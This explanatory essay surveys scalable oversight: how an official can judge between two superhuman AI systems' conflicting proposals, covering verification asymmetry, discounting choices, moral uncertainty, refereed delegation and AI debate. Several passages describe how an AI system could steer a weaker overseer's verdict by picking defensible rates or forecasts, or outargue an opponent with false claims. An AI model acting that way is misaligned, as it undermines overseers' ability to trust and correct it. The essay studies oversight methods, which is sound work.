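# How to judge between two advanced AI proposals that people cannot check themselves

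## The problem of choosing between proposals nobody can check

People already ask AI systems for advice on questions they could not settle alone, and they can put the same question to two systems. If both systems know more than the person asking and give opposite advice, that person has to decide which to follow, if either. Patients face much the same difficulty when two specialists disagree. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, work on this problem because they expect people to lose the ability to check AI's work in one subject after another.

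Suppose a government wants to remove carbon dioxide from the air. System A, an AI system more capable than any scientist the government employs, proposes spreading ground minerals over a stretch of ocean so that the water absorbs more of the gas. System B, which is equally capable, objects that this will collapse the region's fisheries in about eighty years and recommends leaving the water alone. Both systems have explained their recommendations at length and will answer further questions fluently, but the official who must decide can't wait eighty years to see whether the fisheries collapse.

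Researchers call someone in the official's position the *judge*, meaning the person, or sometimes the weaker AI model, that must decide between the systems. She lacks *ground truth*, the correct answer known independently of what the systems or the judge say. In *scalable oversight*, a weaker overseer supervises a more capable AI system. Many scalable oversight methods break a hard task into parts that are easier to evaluate, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue against each other and a weaker judge decides which is right.

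Evan Hubinger (2025) argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that the central difficulty is the lack of ground truth. An overseer who can read what a system did and see whether something went wrong can fix the fault and try again. But a system smarter than its overseer may do things too complex for the overseer to follow, with faults too subtle to catch, and the overseer then has no ground truth to correct it against. Hubinger thought that AI had not yet reached that point. Jan Leike (2026), who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, agreed in *Alignment is not solved*, writing in January 2026 that people could still read and understand what the models produced. He also reported little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no crisp test of success, after much of a year's work on them. Six months after that article, an AI model refuted a conjecture that had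 occupied mathematicians since 1939, and people could easily check the result.

### Checking an answer and producing one

Most scalable oversight depends on the hope that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives everyday examples. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, and any visitor can tell whether a large website works, even though a team of engineers needs years to build it. Computer scientists formalize this idea with two classes of problems. Roughly, NP is the class for which a computer can quickly confirm a proposed solution, and P is the class for which it can quickly find one. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems are easier to check than to solve.

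Checking is not always easier than doing. Wei notes that adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases does nearly the same for a computer program, but someone has to be able to write the key or the tests.

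The Jacobian conjecture shows the asymmetry at its most extreme. It concerns polynomial maps, which send each point to another point by formulas made of sums and products. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how the map stretches space around each point. Where it is not zero the map is reversible locally, meaning that points very close together never land on the same spot. The conjecture was that if the determinant is a non-zero constant, the map is reversible everywhere. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's model Fable. According to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* (2026), the announcement was a casual social media post. The map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

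- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it cannot be reversed. A reader can confirm this by hand. For the second point, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, as required. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, called this an "extremely quick verification" and explained why finding the map was so much harder. More than a thousand coefficients in the determinant had to cancel at once, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs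 mechanically, in an entry dated the same day as the announcement.

The same conjecture also has a less comfortable history. In 2004 the mathematician Carolyn Dean claimed a proof of the two-dimensional case. Agol (2004), in *lectures on Jacobian conjecture*, passed on an announcement by Mel Hochster, who had spent about a hundred hours on every detail of the argument and concluded: "It is correct." The proof did not hold up. MathWorld's *Jacobian Conjecture* still lists the two-dimensional case as open, and counts at least five published incorrect proofs. So on one conjecture an expert's hundred hours failed where a few minutes of arithmetic later succeeded. The difference lies in the form of the answer. A counterexample is a single object that anyone can test, while a long proof is only as good as its weakest step, and the checker does not know which step that is. (Software such as Isabelle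 now takes over much of this labor, provided that someone writes the proof in a formal language.)

System A's proposal has nothing like the three points. Whether the fisheries survive depends on what happens in the water over eighty years, and the official can't settle that with a calculation this week. Wei's closest parallel is the diet "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes a second to propose and years to test on a population. The official could look for early indicators, which can be measured soon and help predict a much later effect, but the two systems may well disagree about what those indicators predict.

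### The dispute over evaluating expert work

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike argued that people can judge work they could not have done themselves. Employers assess their staff in a small fraction of the time the work takes, and buyers compare smartphones they could never build. His most specific evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that had separate committees review the same papers. Writing a paper takes perhaps a thousand hours or more, and Leike estimates that a full set of reviews takes about twelve. The committees still agreed 77 percent of the time on whether to accept a paper.

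That figure is weaker than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on about 62 percent of them. Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) describes a 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease that helped guide its field for nearly twenty years despite containing clear evidence of fraud.

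Leike has a better argument, which does not depend on any conference. If good work were no easier to recognize than to produce, a person who solved a hard problem could never convince anyone else, and everyone else would have to solve it themselves. Human knowledge does accumulate, so people must be able to recognize much good work that they could not have produced.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, takes the other side. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) starts from a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The client does not know enough to see that the request makes no sense. Wentworth thinks the client's ignorance usually limits delegated work more than any shortage of expertise does. Someone with no knowledge of a field cannot tell its experts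 from its confident frauds. Worse, such a client does not notice when the work has failed, and so cannot correct it by trial and error, the usual remedy for bad advice.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth extends the point to ordinary shopping. He expects that most things in his house are worse than they need to be in ways he never noticed, and that manufacturers have little reason to fix faults buyers don't see. Several readers objected that this answers a different claim. Leike's side holds that checking is easier than producing, which can be true even if checking is hard. A person can tell that a water bottle doesn't leak without knowing how to make one, and the bottle's unnoticed faults matter little to this claim unless making a better bottle would be easier than finding them.

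The objection is fair for shopping, but it gives the official little help. She needs to be able to check the proposals with the resources she has, and checking can be easier than designing an ocean intervention yet still too hard for her. Leike himself lists conditions that weaken the principle. Work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than honest work, and it is an open question how much of the advantage remains when the evaluator gets no feedback from the real world, as when a reviewer dares not run a piece of code. For questions like the ocean plan, these caveats largely support the pessimist's conclusion, because the official would get no such feedback for eighty years and cannot rule out that one of the systems is misleading her.

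Two things count in her favor. Wentworth concedes that a client who understands somewhat more usually does somewhat better, even without becoming an expert. Unlike the client in the video, she also has a second expert, which has already named a specific fault in the first expert's plan.

### Facts, forecasts and values

The official needs to know what the two systems disagree about before asking which is right. Wentworth uses the word *delta* for a small difference in belief that accounts for most of the disagreement between two parties through its effect on their other beliefs. In the ocean case, the delta could be about a present fact, a forecast or a value.

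The three are easy to mistake for one another. Suppose the plan brings a benefit G, a collapse of the fisheries would be a loss L, and the probability of collapse is p. Spreading the minerals is worthwhile, on average, if p × L is smaller than G. Suppose also that both systems count the loss as ten times the benefit, so the plan makes sense only if p is below 10 percent. If system A puts p at 2 percent and system B puts it at 40, they give opposite advice because their forecasts differ. Now suppose both put p at 5 percent, but A still counts the loss as ten times the benefit while B counts it as thirty times. B's limit drops to about 3 percent, and the official hears the same two recommendations as before, this time because the systems disagree about how much a fishery is worth.

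The forecasts may differ, in turn, over a fact about the present, such as how much of a toxic metal the ground mineral contains. If so, the official is lucky, because they can send a sample to a laboratory and the result won't depend on how persuasively either system argues.

If two AI systems accept the same measurements but forecast different futures, no experiment can settle the disagreement this year. People can judge the forecasts only indirectly, by how well each forecasting method has done before and whether its assumptions fit what people already know. Discussing his essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith separates fields by the tools available for evaluating their claims. Relativity was a great conceptual leap, but physicists could test its predictions, so for this purpose it belongs with the checkable sciences. Carlsmith thinks people have a worse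 record of evaluating claims where neither experiment nor formal proof helps much, as in philosophy and in thinking about the far future.

Values raise a different problem, because a system's greater capability gives it no special standing on them. Wentworth imagines an AI that gives him a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values. He could not verify it, however sound the logic, because he does not understand his own values well enough to tell whether the proof starts from the right ones. The problem is harder for a government, which chooses on behalf of several million people, some of them not yet born.

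In practice the three are mixed, often in a single word. "Collapse" in system B's objection might mean that the fish disappear, or that catches fall by half and many boats go out of business. If system A predicts the same fall but calls it an acceptable decline, the two disagree about what people should accept, even though the dispute sounds like one about marine biology. One way to find out what they disagree about is to ask each system what it would recommend if the other's forecast were correct. If A would still recommend spreading the minerals, the disagreement isn't about the forecast.

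### The better of two proposals may still be bad

Suppose the official does conclude that A's plan is better than B's. To choose between them, she only needs to know whether A's plan is worth more than leaving the water alone. To certify A's plan, she must know that it meets some fixed standard, and she can't learn that from the ranking. One plan could be better than the other and both could still lead to outcomes she doesn't want. The minerals might absorb far less carbon than A expects and also damage the fisheries, while untreated water might warm until the fish leave anyway.

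Comparing two proposals can take less knowledge than rating each one, because errors common to both may cancel. If the two systems rely on the same estimate of future warming and it is too low, both options may look better than they are by a similar amount. That would leave their ranking unchanged, even though the rating of each option would be too high. The errors don't cancel if warming hurts one option much more than the other. Developers already use comparisons heavily in training. Leike reports that OpenAI needed only about 50,000 of them for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. Such training teaches a model which of two answers people prefer, but the preferred answer may only be the better of two wrong ones.

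Certifying a proposal is also hard because it is easier to confirm a fault than to confirm that there are none. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay describes asking an AI system whether a piece of research is missing anything important. The commenter can usually confirm a gap that the system names, but has no comparable way to confirm an answer that nothing is missing. Wentworth concludes that, for dangerous systems, a single property that is both essential to safety and hard to verify is enough to block approval, however many other properties pass. The same applies in the ocean case.

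System B's objection is therefore stronger evidence against A's plan than for B's own advice. If the official confirms the fault, she has a reason to reject the minerals, but she still does not know how the ocean will fare without them. If she finds the objection mistaken, she has one less reason to reject the plan, but it may have other faults that B missed. She should be free to reject both proposals, so she needs a standard that does not depend on comparing them.

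## Settling what "better" means before comparing

To write such a standard, the official has to decide how much each effect of the plan matters, which she can't work out from the facts alone. Suppose the two systems agree on every fact. Spreading the minerals brings a benefit worth 100 now and a loss worth 500 in year 80, with both figures adjusted for how likely each effect is. System A still recommends the plan and system B opposes it, though neither has made a mistake.

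They differ over *discounting*, the practice of giving an effect less weight the later it comes. At a yearly rate r, a loss of L in t years counts today as L / (1 + r)^t. System A discounts at 3 percent. Since 1.03^80 is about 10.6, the loss of 500 counts as about 47, well under the benefit, which favors A's plan. System B discounts at 1 percent, which divides the loss by only about 2.2. The loss then counts as about 226, more than the benefit, which supports B's objection. The discounted loss equals the benefit at a rate of about 2.03 percent.

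Expert opinion doesn't settle the choice, because that balance point is almost the same as the median rate experts recommend. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 200 academics who had published on the subject. Their recommended rates ran from 0 to 10 percent, with a median of 2 percent, at which the loss counts as about 103 and B wins narrowly. About 92 percent would be comfortable with a rate somewhere between 1 and 3 percent, but B wins at some rates in that range and loses at others.

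Governments have crossed the same line. *Circular A-4* (2025) describes how new US guidance lowered the central rate from 3 percent to 2. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the guidance took effect for proposed rules in March 2024, and the White House budget office withdrew it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version. Given the same evidence about the ocean throughout, an American official who used the central rate would have approved the ocean plan, narrowly rejected it for most of a year, then approved it again.

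The rate also depends on a forecast. Many governments start from the Ramsey rule, r = δ + ηg, where δ is the discount on people's welfare merely because they live later, g is the growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If δ is 1 percent and η is 1, a system that expects consumption to grow by 2 percent a year gets a rate of 3 percent, and one that expects no growth gets 1 percent. In that case, A and B would share the same values but disagree about economic growth. The official should therefore ask each system for the parts of its rate as well as the total.

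### What the official has to state first

Several choices besides the discount rate can reverse the verdict, even if the rate stays at A's 3 percent. One is whose interests count. Quartz reports that the first Trump administration's estimate of the harm done by a ton of carbon dioxide counted only harm within the United States, while the Biden administration's counted harm worldwide. In the ocean case, the official must decide whether foreign fishing villages count, and whether a loss to poor people counts for more than the same loss to rich ones. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the British finance ministry, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend weights under which a pound matters about 2.4 times as much to someone with half the income. If the fishing communities earn half as much as the people who benefit from the plan, these weights raise the discounted loss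 from 47 to over 110, and A's plan fails even at 3 percent.

She must also decide how many years to count. A fifty-year period leaves out the collapse, and the figure of 500 itself depends on whether she counts the lost catches for ten years or forever. Very long periods can also give implausible results when the discount rate is close to zero. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, imagines a flaw in the climate that will cost 0.01 percent of output every year from 2200 onward. At a near-zero rate, removing it would justify spending 15 percent of the world's consumption today, about $7 trillion, which he calls absurd. It is also uncertain whether anyone can foresee effects that distant. Prices change over such periods too. Sterner and Persson (2008), in *An Even Sterner Review*, showed how much climate estimates change when goods that markets don't supply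 become scarcer relative to everything else. Freeman and Groom would by default let the value of what ecosystems provide rise as fast as incomes, which they expect to grow by 1.5 percent a year. On that assumption, the fishery loss counts as about 155, again at a 3 percent discount rate.

Risk can matter as much as time. Freeman and Groom propose a standard schedule of discount rates that starts at 3 percent and falls for later years, and a lower schedule for projects such as pandemic preparedness that pay off most when society is in serious trouble ("social insurance"). The loss in year 80 counts as about 61 on the standard schedule and about 197 on the insurance schedule. So the verdict could depend on whether people would need the fish most in a bad century, when other food was short, or about equally in any century.

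Finally, the official may want to rule some outcomes out, whatever benefits came with them. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* shows the effect of such limits in DICE, a model of the climate and the economy. With no limit on temperature, the policy that best balances costs and benefits lets the world warm by 2.6 °C by 2100 and adds about $120 trillion to wealth compared with current policy. A ban on exceeding 2 °C reduces that gain to $107 trillion, a loss of roughly $12 trillion. A ban on exceeding 1.5 °C is infeasible within the model's constraints. The official's limits could also sacrifice benefits or be impossible to meet. If she rules out any chance of a fishery collapse, she may have to reject every option, including leaving the water untreated, since it would keep warming. She therefore has to name a probability above which a collapse is unacceptable, and accept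 the loss of whatever benefits that limit excludes.

### When the official is unsure of her own values

She may find good arguments for both discount rates. Suppose she is 60 percent confident in A's standard and 40 percent confident in B's. The simplest response is to follow the view she thinks most likely, which favors the minerals. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, call this "My Favorite Theory" and show that its advice depends on how one counts theories. If she notices that her 60 percent is split evenly between two slightly different views, discounting at 2.9 and 3.1 percent, each gets 30 percent. B's standard is now the favorite at 40 percent, so the advice flips even though she hasn't changed her mind about anything.

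The three philosophers argue instead for maximizing *expected choiceworthiness*, which is how strongly each moral view favors an option, averaged over the views and weighted by confidence in each. The plan is worth 100 − 47, or +53, by A's standard and 100 − 226, or −126, by B's. The average is 0.6 × 53 − 0.4 × 126, about −19, so she should leave the water alone. She thinks A's standard is more likely to be right, but she would lose more by wrongly following it than by wrongly following B's.

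This calculation needs a common unit, and critics doubt that rival moral views have one. The ocean case shows why this matters. The figures above are in present value, but the official could equally use year-80 value. The benefit of 100 then grows to 1,064 by A's standard and to 222 by B's, while the loss is 500 by both. The plan is worth +564 on one view and −278 on the other, so the weighted average is about +227 and the calculation now favors the minerals. Each standard still ranks the options as before, but the exchange rate between the standards has changed.

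MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord restrict the rule to views that can be compared. The official can argue that these two can be, because they agree about the present and differ only about the future. The rule would then favor present value. For views with no such common ground, the book proposes rescaling each so that its verdicts vary by the same amount. With only two options, each view then counts in proportion to her confidence in it, and A's plan wins by 60 to 40. This reply makes the method usable, but the official still has to choose the scale and defend it.

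A *moral parliament* needs no common scale. Nick Bostrom published the idea in 2009 in *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, crediting joint work with Toby Ord. Each moral view sends delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. One objection is that this settles very little until someone writes the parliament's rules, and Bostrom called it a metaphor and "a bit under-determined". *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* proposes a specific rule, proportional chances voting, under which an option's probability of winning equals its share of the votes.

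Under that rule a majority can still lose, so it has a reason to compromise. Suppose a smaller plan keeps 70 points of the benefit and causes half the loss. By A's standard it is worth about +47, while a vote that the full plan has a 60 percent chance of winning is worth +32 on average. By B's standard the smaller plan is worth about −43 and the vote −75. Both groups of delegates should therefore accept the smaller plan. Without a third option, however, the delegates in the official's parliament have nothing to bargain over, and a weighted coin toss decides the outcome.

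Another approach is to use the values the official would hold if she were better informed, instead of her present ones. An example on the discussion site LessWrong is Fred, who wants a diamond and picks the wrong one of two boxes. A friend who knows where the diamond is would say that Fred really wants the other box. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) extended this idea to humanity as a goal for advanced AI. The AI would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and were the people they aspire to be, and act on the wishes that converge.

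People's extrapolated wishes may not converge. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists this as a main objection, along with the difficulty of building such a system. One assessment it quotes calls the task "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless" for ordinary programming. The proposal addresses disagreement by having the AI act only where wishes agree. Yudkowsky also meant the procedure as a starting point, and wrote in a mailing-list reply that humanity's extrapolated wishes might be to change the procedure itself.

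If better-informed people would still disagree about fish and carbon, the official has no standard to judge by. If they would agree, she would probably have to trust a system to tell her so, which would put her in the same position as Wentworth with the refrigerator that an AI had proved best by his own values. She could still try a more modest version by letting the people affected hear both systems before asking what they want. Some of the experts in Drupp and colleagues' survey wanted the public to take part in such decisions.

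### Exchanging standards

Letting the systems propose the standard is risky, even though they understand the issues better than she does, because the choice of rate can decide the verdict. A's plan comes out ahead at any rate above 2.03 percent, and B's advice does at any rate below it. A system can therefore steer her toward a particular verdict without saying anything false about the ocean. It can choose a rate that many experts accept and defend it with real arguments. If changing the rate isn't enough, it can adjust the period, the weights or the treatment of risk. An honest system may do the same unintentionally if it settles on its advice first and then looks for reasons.

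The remedy seems to be for the official to settle her standard before she sees either proposal. Nordhaus, however, quotes a warning from the economist Tjalling Koopmans that nobody can comfortably choose a discount rate before knowing what it implies. She can meet both demands by first testing the standard on other decisions, such as those about flood defenses, nuclear waste or Nordhaus's $7 trillion repair. She can revise it where its implications seem plainly wrong, and only then apply it to the ocean. She has already read the proposals in this case, but testing the standard on other decisions at least makes it harder to tailor it to one of them.

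She can also ask each system to rank both proposals by the other system's stated standard. If both reverse their advice, so that A opposes the minerals and B supports them, the dispute is about values and more oceanography won't help. If both keep their original advice, the dispute is about facts or forecasts.

Economists have run something close to this test on each other's work. In 2006 a British government review led by Nicholas Stern called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions and put the cost of emitting a ton of carbon at $311. Nordhaus's DICE model gave an optimal carbon price of about $17. When Nordhaus replaced his own rate of pure time preference, the δ of the Ramsey rule, with Stern's 0.1 percent, his model's price rose to $159. Changing this one ethical parameter closed nearly half the gap in dollars, and the rest came from other differences between the models.

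He then kept Stern's δ but raised η from 1 to 2.25 so that the model again matched observed interest rates and savings, and the price fell back to under $20. The official should be careful, because changing one part of a standard can give a very different result from changing all of it. Dietz and Stern (2014) later kept a high δ in Nordhaus's model but changed its assumptions about growth, damage and risk. They found that strong controls on emissions were still the best policy, so Stern's conclusion did not rest on his ethics alone.

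The test is only useful if the systems answer it honestly, but the official can check much of the answer by calculating the ranking herself from a system's stated forecast and the standard. She should have both systems commit to their forecasts before either learns which standard she favors, because a system can steer the verdict by changing the 500 as easily as by changing the rate.

The result may well be mixed. Suppose that A predicts a loss of 500 and B predicts 1,500, with the benefit still at 100. The loss then counts today as follows:

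| | Under A's standard (3%) | Under B's standard (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| A's forecast (500) | 47: spread the minerals | 226: leave the water alone |
| B's forecast (1,500) | 141: leave the water alone | 677: leave the water alone |

Only system A changes its advice when given the other system's standard. If the official decides on 1 percent, she can stop there, because both forecasts lead to the same choice. If she decides on 3 percent, the choice depends on whether the loss is nearer 500 or 1,500, so she has to find out why the two systems predict such different losses.

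## Narrowing the disagreement to one step a person can check

Suppose both forecasts come from the same computer model of the ocean, which simulates eighty years in 1,048,576 steps of about 40 minutes each. Both systems start from the same measurements, but system A reports a loss of 500 and system B a loss of 1,500. The official doesn't have the computing power to run the whole model, but she can run one step, which is enough to settle the disagreement if she can find the right one.

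She asks both systems for the state of the simulated ocean at the halfway point, after step 524,288. If the two states differ, the systems diverged in the first half; otherwise, they diverged in the second. She then asks about the middle of that half, and continues in the same way. Because 1,048,576 is 2^20, 20 comparisons leave a single step, with both systems agreeing about the ocean just before it and disagreeing just after. She runs that step herself to find out which system got it wrong, or whether both did. Doubling the number of steps adds only one comparison, so a billion steps need 30.

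She also doesn't have to read the states, which may fill many gigabytes. Each system can instead send a *hash*, a short string of characters computed from the data. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different states with the same hash, so a system that has sent one can't later swap in a different version of the ocean.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013), in *Refereed delegation of computation*, used this kind of search to let a weak computer hand work to powerful, untrusted ones. The weak computer gives the same task to several servers and gets the correct answer as long as at least one of them is honest. They built a version for Windows programs and ran it on live cloud servers. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, trace the idea of checking powerful parties by setting them against each other to work by Uriel Feige and colleagues from 1988 onward. In a 1997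 paper from that work, Feige and Joe Kilian had two all-powerful "provers" argue opposite sides before a checker with limited time.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI itself, in cases where two companies claim different results from the same training run of a neural network. The referee finds the training step where the two runs first differ, then the single operation within that step, and repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. A company with no rival to point out its errors would have to supply a cryptographic proof of its work, which takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program.

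Honest parties can also end up in a dispute. Computers round numbers as they go, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and two types of chip may add in different orders. Arun and colleagues had to write software that fixes the order, which added about 60 percent to the running time of a one-billion-parameter language model on one common chip. An ocean model would also need a fixed order, because small differences in a simulated ocean can grow into large ones. The method also fails if every party is dishonest, because the referee exposes all but one of them and accepts the wrong result from the last.

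### Debate as a game with one winner

Most disagreements are not about the output of a program. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a similar contest for arguments in ordinary language. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, so each benefits from exposing the other's mistakes. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

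"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. One system says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither lists everything relevant, such as the beaches or the price of flights. The full case for either destination is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows only one branch, which the opponents choose because they expect it to decide the dispute. A system that changes its answer to Hawaii halfway through concedes the debate.

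The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Counting prime numbers shows why that might be true. There are six primes below 16, but suppose a system claims seven. The judge asks it to split the total between the lower and upper halves of the range, so it has to give a false count for at least one half. It says there are four below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which is false. Its opponent points to the upper half, and the system has to split again. It might claim one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, then that one of those two is either 14 or 15, and finally that 15 is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. The same game would settle a count over 2^100 numbers in about 100 rounds, provided the opponent always knows which half is false.

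Irving and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to compare debate with direct judging. A judge who can only check a finished answer is limited to problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check. Debate with perfect play reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, as well as problems such as finding perfect play in a board game with a limited number of turns. A computer can solve such a game by trying one line of play after another and reusing the same memory, though this might take longer than the age of the universe.

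The difference comes from the opponent's replies. With one system, the judge can learn whether there is an answer x to the question q that passes her check, H(q, x). With two, she can learn whether there is an x that passes her check, H(q, x, y), for every reply y. A claim that White can win at chess has the same form: there is a move such that, whatever Black does, there is another move, and so on. Nobody could write out a winning answer to every possible reply, but two perfect players can play one game, and a novice can see who won. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every", and if the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, the judge can settle the class of questions called PSPACE.

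Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. The theorem assumes that the systems have unlimited computing power and that the judge's check never errs, and neither is true in real debates.

### What the judge has to assume

At least one side must have both the incentive and the ability to expose the other's error. The zero-sum reward is meant to supply the incentive. The ability depends on the two systems being about equally strong, since a much stronger one could make false claims that its opponent can't refute. Irving and colleagues propose training a system against a copy of itself to keep the sides even. The official, however, has two different systems and can't easily tell whether they are equally good at oceanography. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that it is realistic to assume equal ability and a truthful side, and they consider truthfulness the greater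 worry. If A and B share a mistake, neither has any reason to raise it, so the official never looks at it.

The judge must also answer the final small question correctly. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it to one inference, and she may be able to see that the conclusion follows from the premises without knowing what many of the terms mean. They admit that this may leave readers uneasy, and they treat how well people make such checks as a question for experiments. People also tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If system A opens with a false claim that the official has always believed, even a correct refutation may not persuade the official.

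Finally, the dispute must divide into parts so that at least one part is false whenever the conclusion is false. A sum has this property, as in the primes example. A conclusion based on many pieces of weak evidence may not, because each piece can be sound while the overall judgment is badly mistaken. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater state its confidence in every point, so that the opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated its confidence in that point. They add that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

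If the official distrusts the contest, she might ask whether one system could prove its case without an opponent. Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s that a single powerful prover can convince a limited checker of any true answer in PSPACE. But the proof methods need an exact mathematical description of every step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the theorems become false when some steps require consulting a black box, such as a person whose judgment nobody can write down as a formula. Adding a competing prover makes efficient checking possible again.

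Chen and colleagues found a method that needs only one prover when the conclusion is *robust*, meaning that changing a small share of the judgments behind it would not change the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion rests on a million judgments and would survive errors in any 1 percent of them. To reverse it, a system has to falsify more than 10,000 judgments, and an official who checks 500 at random has a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one of those. The full method also has to confirm that the system asked the right questions. If a single wrong judgment could change the conclusion, spot checks won't protect her, and she needs an opposing system that can point to the error.

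### Making honesty affordable

The 2018 theorem allows both sides unlimited computation, so the honest side might need an impractically large amount to defend the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem for a large class of problems with a method they call *doubly-efficient debate*. If solving a problem takes T steps, the honest side needs only slightly more, on the order of T × log T. It wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments does not grow with T.

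The simplest version relies on *cross-examination*. System A writes out its whole computation, system B names one place where it sees a mistake, and the judge checks only that place. With a long legal contract, she would read only the disputed passage. Cross-examination can also mean questioning separate copies of a system that can't communicate with one another. A system that is lying then has to keep its story consistent without knowing what its copies have said.

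The method has to allow for human judgments that vary from person to person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. System A goes through the published studies and leaves out those with clear flaws. For each study it leaves out, A states the probability that a person would agree about the flaw. If A puts this at 75 percent for one study and system B objects, a group of human raters judges whether the study has that flaw. A wins if close to 75 percent of them say it does, and otherwise B wins.

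Small errors in such probabilities could still add up over a long computation, so the proof assumes a limit, K, on how sensitive the conclusion is to them. If shifting the probabilities of the individual judgments by up to 1 percentage point can shift the probability of the conclusion by at most 3 points, K is 3. The number of judgments needed grows with K², so the method saves human work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is 1,024 for the ocean model. Even when K is 1, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million samples with the constants printed in the protocol. A practical version would need far smaller constants.

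Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how much of a debate a judge has to read. They treat a computation as a circuit of gates, each combining two bits into one. System A writes down the value of every gate, and system B gives the address of a gate whose value it says is wrong. If there are 2^20 gates, the address takes 20 bits. The judge reads the address, the value A gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs, which is 23 bits in total. In general, she needs to read at most log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits.

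A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on those before it, can reach only about 2^ℓ different positions in the input. If the answer depends on all n input bits, she must read at least log₂ n bits, or about 20 for a million-bit input. The paper gives roughly 20 as the number of bits she needs to read to judge a debate on an input of that size, whatever the problem. This is optimistic because 20 is the minimum, and the paper's formula gives 43 if the check takes a circuit of a trillion gates. Both numbers are tiny, and the paper proves that the same logarithmic growth holds for every problem that debate can settle efficiently.

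An earlier result sounds even stronger. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagined a voter who has time for only a few sound bites of a debate between two candidates. If the candidates encode their statements in the right format, she can read a fixed number of randomly chosen bits and be nearly certain who won, however long the debate was. The format uses so much repetition that almost any false move spoils a large part of the record. The two results are compatible because Condon and colleagues count only the bits read from the debate, while the 2026 figure also includes any bits of the input that the judge reads.

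Both results assume perfect debaters and a judge who never misreads a gate. The official will be reading claims about fish, and evaluating just one may take her a month. The theorems limit how many claims she must check, but each may still be hard to judge.

### Dividing the ocean dispute

A's and B's forecasts probably differ because the two systems put different assumptions into the model or use different models. If they ran the same model on the same measurements, the search by halves would settle any dispute. But two capable systems would then probably get the same number, and neither would gain by lying about a step the official can rerun.

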